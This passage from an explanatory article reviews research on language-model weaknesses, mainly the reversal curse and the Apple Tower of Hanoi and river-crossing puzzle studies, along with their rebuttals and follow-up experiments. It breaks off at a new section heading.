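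It is less clear how much models have improved at noticing when a method no longer applies, because the models Huang and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. The three reasoning models among them kept 82% to 85% of their original scores on the hard edits, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning training may have helped, but it does not explain the gap on scrambled text, since the open-weight models that did badly there were also reasoning models.

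## Facts learned in one direction and asked in the other

Unlike a word problem, a factual question requires a model to recall information from its training, and the model may fail if the training text presented the fact in the opposite order from the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer "Who is B?".

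The failure is surprising because people find the step trivial. Someone who has read that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can say who the first woman in space was.

### Invented people and works

To control what a model had seen, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of new texts. For 30 of the people, every training sentence put the name before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 wordings.

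The researchers then asked about the first two groups, using wordings the model had not seen. The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered exactly right.

| Order in training | Asked in the same direction | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

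A model might have learned something about the reverse direction without being able to produce the name. To check, the researchers gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes, and found no significant difference in any. A comparison of 30 names could miss a small effect, but in 11 of the 12 models the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

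Nothing else they tried helped, including other training settings, a Llama model and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents. The effect also isn't limited to sentences with "is". In another experiment, they trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction put the question before the answer, and less than 7% when the answer came first.

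### The same fact in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues also put the sentence about the invented person in the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. GPT-3 models of every size scored 100%, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one of the two directions. Even a model with 350 million parameters could therefore infer "B is A" when the prompt contained "A is B".

This makes the reversal curse different from a failure of deduction, because a model that could not do the logic would also fail when the sentence is in the prompt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also distinguishes evidence in the prompt from memory in the model's parameters, and treats the curse as a problem of memory alone.

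### Celebrities and their parents

The second main experiment used real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named the right parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each of those parents, ten times per parent because it might name a sibling, and counted one correct answer as a success (pass@10). GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but could not name him as her son. It named the celebrity for 33% of the parents.

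The two percentages cover different sets of questions. GPT-4 had already named the parent in all 1,573 pairs, so on those pairs the comparison is 100% against 33%. This comparison favours naming the parent, because the pairs were selected on GPT-4's success at that task.

The prompt may also have lowered the 33%, because it included an example in which the right response to a question about a little-known woman was "I don't know". OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could have lowered it too. But such training cannot fully explain the result, because the first Llama models, which did not have it, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

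A more serious objection concerns how often each name occurs in training text. Pages about Tom Cruise are common and sometimes mention his mother, but few texts start with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then mention her son. The reverse question therefore changes the direction and also starts from a much rarer name. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. The experiment with invented people avoids this problem because the researchers wrote all the text about them.

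Song lyrics also help to separate the two effects, because the lines of a song are about equally common but almost always appear in the same order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 about the US national anthem. It correctly answered that "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". When asked which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", it gave the one about the rockets' red glare instead of "Gave proof through the night". A rare name cannot explain this failure, although a single example is weak evidence.

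Golovneva and colleagues also argue that more training text will not remove the reversal curse, because while a few facts appear very often and in both orders, many appear only once or twice, and so perhaps in only one order.

### Why training on one direction leaves the other unchanged

Most language models learn by predicting the next token. For the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", training works roughly like this:

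1. The model reads the name and the words after it, and predicts what comes next.
2. Training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token, the start of the film's title, more probable.
3. The same thing happens for the rest of the title, and the sentence ends.

A question such as "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" requires the model to predict Daphne's name from the title of her film, which it never had to do in training.

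In probability theory the two directions are linked. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from the rule that the probability of A and B together can be split in two ways:

p(A, B) = p(A) × p(B | A) = p(B) × p(A | B)

Here p(B | A) is the probability of B given A. If the film's title appears only in texts about Daphne, then p(A | B) must be 1. But a language model produces p(B | A) when given A and p(A | B) when given B, without calculating one from the other, and next-token training does not force the two to agree. A model that predicts B from A very well can therefore still fail completely to predict A from B.

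Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked through the training of very simple models. In the simplest case, the model is a table Θ with a row for each token it might read and a column for each token that might follow. A higher entry makes that next token more probable. Training on A followed by B changes the entries in row A by

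change in Θ(A, v) = η × (1 − p(v | A)) if v is B, and −η × p(v | A) otherwise

where v is any possible next token and η is the size of the training step. The entry for B rises and the others in row A fall. Row B, which determines what the model predicts after reading B, does not change at all.

Tokens in real models share parameters instead of having separate rows, so training on one can affect another. Zhu and colleagues therefore also studied a version in which each token is represented by a long list of random numbers. They proved that when the lists are long enough, the model can learn A to B almost perfectly while its error from B to A stays large, even if the training data contains every other pair in both directions. They extended the analysis to a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models, and checked it in experiments on transformers with several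 layers.

These proofs concern ordinary training and don't rule out left-to-right models learning to reverse facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a one-layer transformer can do so when the training data is prepared differently. A billion-parameter model trained this way solved 50% of the reversal tasks, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

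Automatic reversal would also introduce errors, because many sentences cannot be reversed. Zhu and colleagues point out that a training method that treated both directions alike might learn "tall is John" from "John is tall". Kitouni and colleagues note that "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. But Berglund and colleagues tested facts that can be reversed, and the models did not become any more likely to give the right name.

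### Training on reversed text

If training never requires the model to predict A from B, the obvious remedy is to add training that does. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text together with a reversed copy. Reversing the order of all the words would turn Daphne's sentence into "Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne", which scrambles her name and the film's title. So they also tried reversing the text while keeping names intact, and cutting the text into random chunks and reversing only the order of the chunks.

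They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Berglund and colleagues' style of invented celebrities. The table shows accuracy on reversed questions, in percent.

| Fine-tuning text | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Plus reversed, names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Plus reversed in random chunks | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Keeping names intact helped the model produce names but not descriptions. The random chunks could be up to 25 tokens long, so a description could sometimes stay whole. Accuracy in the original direction hardly changed.

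The gains on real people were much smaller. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, partly on reversed text, and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. With ten attempts, the best version got 10.4% right, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary model trained with the same computing power. It averaged 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, below that ordinary model's 49.4%, because half of its training was on reversed copies of text it also saw in the usual order. An ordinary model trained on the same text without the reversed copies averaged 47.5%.

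Models trained on reversed text also fail to answer some questions. In a test on 100,000 invented biographies, one such model recovered 99.0% of people's full names from six biographical details but none from a birth date alone. The name came after all the details in the reversed biographies, so the model had learned to predict it from all of them together.

### Models that do not write left to right

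Another remedy is to change what a model predicts in training. Some models learn by filling in blanks, so they sometimes have to predict an earlier word from later ones. The 2023 paper *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* compared one such model, GLM, with Llama on facts that gave the name before the description in training. When the question gave the description and asked for the name, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

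Kitouni and colleagues found that it matters how much of the text is hidden during training. If the share is always the same, a long name may never be hidden completely, and the model can guess the rest from the part it sees. They therefore hid a random share each time. On a simple matching task, their model scored 100% in both directions, while a left-to-right model scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards.

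In their test on real Wikipedia text, the improvement was smaller. Small models trained to fill in random blanks scored 11% forwards and 7.9% backwards, compared with 14% and 4.3% for left-to-right models of the same size. The method narrowed the gap partly by lowering the forward score. Mistral 7B, a much larger left-to-right model, scored 21% forwards and 5.2% backwards. Its backward score had been about the same at the start of fine-tuning.

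Generating text in a different order does not fully solve the problem either. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in gradually, without having to go from left to right. *DiffER* (2026) reports that they still show the reversal curse, and attributes this partly to training data that presents facts mostly in one direction.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined what such remedies change inside a model. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model released in 2025, scored close to 0% on reversed questions. The researchers then placed a copy of each training sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence. Gemma still wrote from left to right, but the description now appeared before the name it had to produce. On the invented celebrities, it scored 45.0%, and BERT, an older and much smaller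 model that fills in blanks, scored 86.4%. Both models scored 0% when the researchers never blanked out the names.

The researchers then compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. If a model stored each fact once and could read it in either direction, the two patterns should be closely related. The patterns were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell the step between a fact and its reverse apart from the step between that fact and certain others, which in Gemma's case included unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models had probably stored each direction separately. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so the two directions could still be linked in a nonlinear way.

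### Frontier models with and without reasoning

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without giving the models any tools. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. The Wikipedia passage names the band first, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band.

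For each model, the researchers selected the facts it could complete when given the original passage up to the answer. They then asked about those facts without the passage. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. The reversal curse persists in recent models, but it is far milder for ordinary facts than for invented people, where models failed almost completely.

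The two results are compatible because Wikipedia is only one source of training text, and other pages may well present the same facts in the opposite order. So GPT-5's 74% does not show that it can learn a fact in one direction and recall it in the other. The reverse questions may also be easier than they look, because the researchers added details when a question would otherwise have had several answers. One question asks which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* premiered at a certain festival, and a model could find the answer from the director's name.

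Reasoning cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, raising its score by about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones. The gap did not narrow for the small Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to think step by step. A knowledge benchmark that asks every question in the usual direction would therefore overstate GPT-5's recall much more when reasoning is off than when it is on.

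It is less obvious why reasoning helps, since these questions need no chain of deductions. The model may recall related facts, such as other bands from the same city, until one leads to the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning brings out simple facts that a model otherwise could not produce, but false statements in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

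No published test appears to measure the gap for 2025 or 2026 models that can search the web. Search should help a great deal with published facts, because it can put the fact in the prompt, where even small models could reverse it. Berglund and colleagues observed that a simple Google search identifies the celebrities' parents. Calderon and colleagues' study also predates GPT-6 Astra and includes no Anthropic models.

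### A failure of logic or of recall

Berglund and colleagues wrote that the reversal curse can be seen as a basic failure of logical deduction during training, though they called this a simplification. Calderon and colleagues argue that it is a failure of recall. When they gave models four possible answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers reason that if the models could recognize the answer, they must have stored the link in both directions and only had trouble retrieving it.

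That conclusion goes further than the evidence. With Love and Money among the options, a model can start from the band, recall that Bobby Paterson was its bassist, and match him to the question. This uses only the forward direction. The multiple-choice results show that the model has the information and can use it, but not that it has stored a link from the bassist to the band.

For the invented people, the description did not make the right name any more probable, so there is no sign that the model learned a reverse link. For Wikipedia facts, a link may exist but be too weak to produce the answer without reasoning. The curse can therefore be a failure to learn the reverse or a failure to recall it. Neither shows that a model cannot reverse a statement in its prompt.

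Human memory also depends on direction. Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite experiments in which people found backward recall harder. Calderon and colleagues compare their results to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, or recognizing an answer that one could not have produced. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which people learn a fact in one direction and do no better than chance in the other. They did not test people on the invented celebrities, so we can only guess how much better people would do than the models.

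## Puzzles that grow in size

Questions about invented celebrities test what a model has stored during training. A model doesn't need stored facts to solve a puzzle if the prompt states all the rules, and researchers can make the puzzle harder by adding pieces without changing those rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four such puzzles. Four of the six researchers had also worked on GSM-Symbolic.

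Once a puzzle passed a certain size, the models stopped solving it, and their chains of reasoning became shorter instead of longer. Shojaee and colleagues published the paper in June 2025, and it drew newspaper coverage and several published rebuttals. They later removed some of the largest puzzles and added an appendix of replies. One model made its first mistake after about 100 moves on one puzzle and after about four on another, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover both, though much of the debate treated the four puzzles as a single result.

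### The four puzzles

- Tower of Hanoi: n disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and must get the whole stack to the third peg.
- Checker Jumping: n red checkers and n blue ones face each other in a row, with one empty space between them, and the two colours must swap sides. A checker can only move forwards, either by sliding into the space or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour.
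- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. It holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: n blocks start in two stacks and must end up in one stack that alternates between them. The solver can move only the top block of a stack.

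In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way before moving the largest one, and then move them all again to put them back on top. The minimum number of moves M(n) is therefore

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. The number of moves grows more slowly in Checker Jumping, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour. With one of each, the three moves are a red slide, a blue jump over red and another red slide. In the other two puzzles, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the puzzle's size.

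Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because they could not separate the effects of difficulty and contamination on contests such as AIME. They mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones built on the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

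Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times and had to give a complete list of moves each time. A program then replayed the list. One illegal move made the attempt a failure, but unnecessary moves did not.

### Where accuracy fell to zero

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The pattern held when the researchers gave both kinds the same total number of tokens, which let ordinary models make more attempts, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded (pass@k).

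The table shows roughly where the reasoning models stopped succeeding.

| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy neared zero | Moves needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks | at least 30 |

The size at which models failed varied somewhat. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none of the nine-disk ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but could not solve the River Crossing puzzle that takes 11.

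Reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, up to about the size at which the models began to fail. Past that size the chains got shorter, even though most were well below the 64,000-token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the shortening as a sign that these models have a built-in limit on how much reasoning they apply to harder problems.

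The researchers also checked every complete solution Claude tried while reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early but went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the correct solution late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it never found a correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong answer.

In another experiment, the prompt included pseudocode for solving the puzzle. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Since following a method should take less work than finding one, the researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

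The experiment is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. The Hanoi pseudocode determines every move. Models probably knew the algorithm already, so it is no surprise that providing it didn't help, but the result does suggest that they had difficulty carrying it out. The researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping to show that the result did not depend on a famous algorithm. The pseudocode for that puzzle tries every possible slide and jump and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it must still search for the solution, so a failure does not show that the model cannot carry out prescribed steps.

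### Whether the answers were too long

The best-known rebuttal is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflect limits on the length of an answer. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the full list takes about

10 × (2^n − 1) tokens

Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where listing the moves takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit.

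In an earlier version of his comment, Lawsen tried to explain this by assuming that models write out the full list at every step of their reasoning, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, he argued that models choose to stop early, and cited a transcript in which one stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". This may partly explain why the chains of reasoning got shorter. But a list that a model cuts short should be correct up to the point where it stops. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

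Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether answer length explains the failures by removing the need for long answers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for only the next few moves, and continued from the resulting position in a new prompt. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Answer length makes 15 disks impossible, but it cannot be the main reason for failure at eight.

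Their method may have added a new difficulty, because a model that starts in the middle of a puzzle has to work out which part of the solution comes next. In another version, two copies of the model took turns, and they began to struggle at only four disks. In most of these trials, the copies made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing, which looks more like losing the plan than carrying it out incorrectly.

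Lawsen began his comment as a joke, and Claude Opus wrote most of the text. He thought Claude deserved to be first author, but the preprint site did not allow it. He has since corrected errors in the comment and acknowledged that he ran too few trials in one of its experiments. These are good reasons not to treat the comment as a careful refutation, but its main criticism of River Crossing is correct.

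### Small errors over many moves

A model could know exactly how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and still fail because it occasionally writes a wrong move. If it gets each move right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt, its chance of completing m moves is

p^m

The table shows the results for two levels of accuracy.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
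|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | near zero | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake in every thousand moves would therefore appear to collapse between 8 and 12 disks without any change in its ability to reason. Small improvements in accuracy also allow much longer solutions. A model with per-move accuracy p has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) moves without a mistake, which is about 69 moves at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. On a benchmark of single moves, this tenfold gain would appear as an improvement of less than one percentage point.

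Shojaee and colleagues objected that some failures came too early for a model that was steadily executing an algorithm. Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Random errors could produce this pattern in individual attempts. If each move has a 1% chance of error, half of all attempts contain a mistake within the first 69 moves, while a quarter get past move 138 without one.

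However, a constant error rate does not fit all of Claude's results. If the first mistake comes around move 50, the error rate is about 2% per move, and success at eight disks would be under 1%, as observed. But the same rate would give only 53% success at five disks, where Claude was nearly perfect, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

The Apple team also argued against random error by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose its most probable token (greedy decoding). The model then failed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random token choice as the cause of the collapse, but a model can still make mistakes under greedy decoding.

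### Execution without planning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably models carry out a long task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Without written reasoning, most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

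The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, partly because their own earlier mistakes influenced them. When the researchers replaced some earlier totals with wrong ones, the models made more errors at turn 100, even though they only had to add the next number to their last total. Larger non-reasoning models had the same problem, but reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not. The effect is therefore less likely to explain the Apple results, which include reasoning models, although a model that lists hundreds of moves in its final answer may not reason between them.

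Sinha and colleagues then gave each model many words at once and measured how many it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. At that rate it would solve ten-disk Hanoi puzzles about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a model can add numbers in any order, while each Hanoi move depends on the position after the previous move.

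*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers asked models for only the first c moves of a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle and gave them a rule for finding each move. The solver writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 in the third place, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers also labelled the disks in random order so that models could not recite a memorized list. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still failed as c increased.

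To explain the shape of the decline, Raju and Netrapalli assume that tiny errors in a model's attention build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which represents the rate of these errors, and q, the number of different directions in which they can push the output. If q is 2, it simplifies to

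accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

The next table compares this curve with a constant error rate. Both are set to give 50% accuracy at 127 moves, the length of a seven-disk solution, so the numbers illustrate the curves' shapes and are not measurements.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 127 | 50% | 50% |
| 255 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,023 | 0.4% | 1% |

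The second curve stays close to 100% for longer and then drops faster, which better matches Claude's near-perfect score at five disks and failure at eight. Across eight tasks, Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula usually fitted well, while a constant error rate did not. A good fit with two adjustable numbers is weak evidence that attention is the cause, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. But the Hanoi experiment shows that models fail on long solutions even when they don't have to find the method.

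This agrees with what happened when the Apple team supplied the Hanoi algorithm. The two teams differ mainly in how they describe the models' inability to carry out steps reliably. Shojaee and colleagues call it a limit on reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli attribute it to accumulated noise. On either description, unreliable execution best explains most of the Tower of Hanoi failures at around eight disks.

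### River Crossing with 11 moves

Compounding errors cannot explain the River Crossing results in the same way. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves 99% of the time, and even with 95% accuracy it would succeed 57% of the time. Its success rate would fall below 5% only if its accuracy were under about 76% per move, and errors that frequent are more than occasional slips.

The reasoning traces suggest that models had trouble with the rules themselves. Shojaee and colleagues print part of Claude's work on a puzzle with only two pairs. Claude sent both actors across and left both agents behind. This is allowed because neither actor is with the other's agent, but Claude treated it as a problem. The researchers suspect that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, so models had few examples to learn from.

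The original study also included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, since six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Lawsen pointed this out and claimed that models had lost marks for correctly recognizing these puzzles as impossible, though he gave no examples of a model doing so. In the revised paper, the Apple team restricts the analysis to fewer pairs, explaining that six or more need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They maintain that their conclusion still holds because models were already failing at three pairs. That is a fair reply, since the three-pair puzzle has a solution.

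A newer model did much better on the solvable versions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles with between two and 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four people. It had little difficulty when the boat held two or four. The two-person puzzles should include the three-pair one that the Apple team's models failed to solve, so that failure seems specific to those models rather than a general limit. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

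If the boat holds four, one pair can stay with it and take another pair across on each trip. Every actor is then always with their own agent, so the solver never has to check the rule about rival agents. Gemini's success with 100 pairs therefore shows that it could reliably repeat the same two steps over 197 crossings. The failures with four or five pairs are a better test of planning, and they suggest that River Crossing's difficulty depends more on how tightly the rules restrict the choices than on how many people have to cross.

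### Checker Jumping and Blocks World

Occasional slips also cannot explain why models fail so early in Checker Jumping. With four checkers of each colour, the solution takes 24 moves, and a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete it 98% of the time. Checkers cannot move backwards, so a single bad move can block the row for good, even if it is legal. Failure to plan ahead is therefore a plausible explanation.

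A model that loses track of the board could produce the same result, because it may choose a sensible move for an outdated position. The Apple team's answer format lists only moves, which makes these errors hard to tell apart. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of Checkers Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi, has models write the new position along with each move. Researchers can then see whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one and updated the board incorrectly.

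In Blocks World, failures appear even earlier. A four-block puzzle starts with B on A and D on C, and the goal is a single stack with D at the bottom, followed by B, C and A. It can be done in seven moves, but DeepSeek-R1 solved it only 44.1% of the time, and never at temperature zero. Long answers and compounding errors cannot explain failures on a puzzle with such a short solution.

Part of the difficulty may have come from the instructions. The prompt that Lawsen quotes asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the grading program accepted any valid one. Finding a short solution is fairly easy, but proving that it is the shortest can be very hard for a computer when there are many blocks. A model that followed the prompt might have spent its effort looking for a shorter solution than it needed. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the minimum, but its main text still gives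 that as the objective. Testing the same model with both prompts would show whether the wording mattered.

### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with answers under 5,000 tokens. A correct program shows that a model can express a general method, because the same program solves the puzzle for any number of disks. But writing it is a standard programming exercise, so the model may have memorized the answer.

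Shojaee and colleagues made this objection in their reply, comparing a model that writes code to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The software gives the right answer, but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands the method. This is a good reason to test models without tools, but failure without tools is still not a good guide to what models can do with them. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in a comment on the Apple study, reported that a model called a puzzle impossible when working in plain text, but solved it and much larger versions once it had tools.

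Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, defended the Apple paper in a newsletter post that answered seven objections:

- People also struggle with long puzzles. Marcus replied that we build computers to do things that people cannot.
- The answers were too long. He accepted this for the largest puzzles but noted that eight disks were well within the limit.
- The lead author was an intern. He dismissed this as a personal attack that also ignored her experienced co-authors.
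- Larger models might do better. He agreed that some might, but said that nobody could predict which puzzles they would solve.
- Models can solve the puzzles with code. He saw this as support for combining neural networks with conventional programs.
- Four puzzles are too few. He agreed that the study was limited but considered it consistent with earlier evidence.
- The findings were not new. He replied that this did not make them wrong.

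His answer about length is correct, and the later experiments support it. His answer about people is less relevant to whether models can reason. A calculator should be more reliable than a person, but if people who understand the Tower of Hanoi also make mistakes over 255 moves, a model's mistake does not show that it lacks understanding. The Apple team did not test people on the same puzzles.

### A million moves without a mistake

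If unreliable execution causes the Hanoi failures, checking each move should prevent them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a model for each move. Each call receives only the information needed for that move, so a growing record of earlier moves cannot distract the model.

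MAKER asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards badly formatted responses, because a model that gets the format wrong may have made other mistakes. If one response is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote chooses correctly with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each response is 99% accurate, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake. A lead of four raises this to 99%. The calculation assumes independent responses, so it would be too optimistic if a model tended to repeat the same mistake.

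MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough. The result shows that the individual moves were not too difficult, but not that a model could have organized the work, because the researchers decided in advance how to divide the task. This may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it the puzzle in pieces. They shortened each answer but left the model to work out how to continue, and they did not use voting to correct its mistakes.

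### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) applied the same approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of the original four. It tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 along with older models. Accuracy still fell sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The failure therefore persists in models from late 2025, although newer models would still have improved if they failed only at larger sizes.

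On the Tower of Hanoi, a model that follows a correct algorithm but makes rare slips would collapse just as abruptly as one that matches patterns. This makes it harder to accept the interpretation of Utsho and colleagues, who propose that a model with a genuine algorithm should get gradually worse as puzzles grow, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. They use the formula for these compounding errors and acknowledge that it produces a sharp collapse. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but a gradual decline has such a point too.

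There is some evidence of a more systematic method in Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro, in its written reasoning, listed which blocks had to come off before it could reach the ones it needed, then dealt with them in order. It still did well when the researchers disguised the puzzle, which makes simple recall of familiar examples less likely. The number of reasoning tokens rose steadily with the complexity of the plan, whereas the models in the Apple study cut their reasoning short as they began to fail.

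## Simple questions that strong models still miss

Models have also missed questions that, unlike large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, most people can answer in seconds. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina and colleagues asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has, for example, three brothers and six sisters. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Most models of the time usually got such questions wrong. GPT-4o did best but failed about a third of the time, and success rates changed sharply when the researchers changed only the numbers.

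Later reasoning models do much better on the original question, but it has been public since June 2024, so some of them may have learned the answer in training.

### Walk or drive to the car wash

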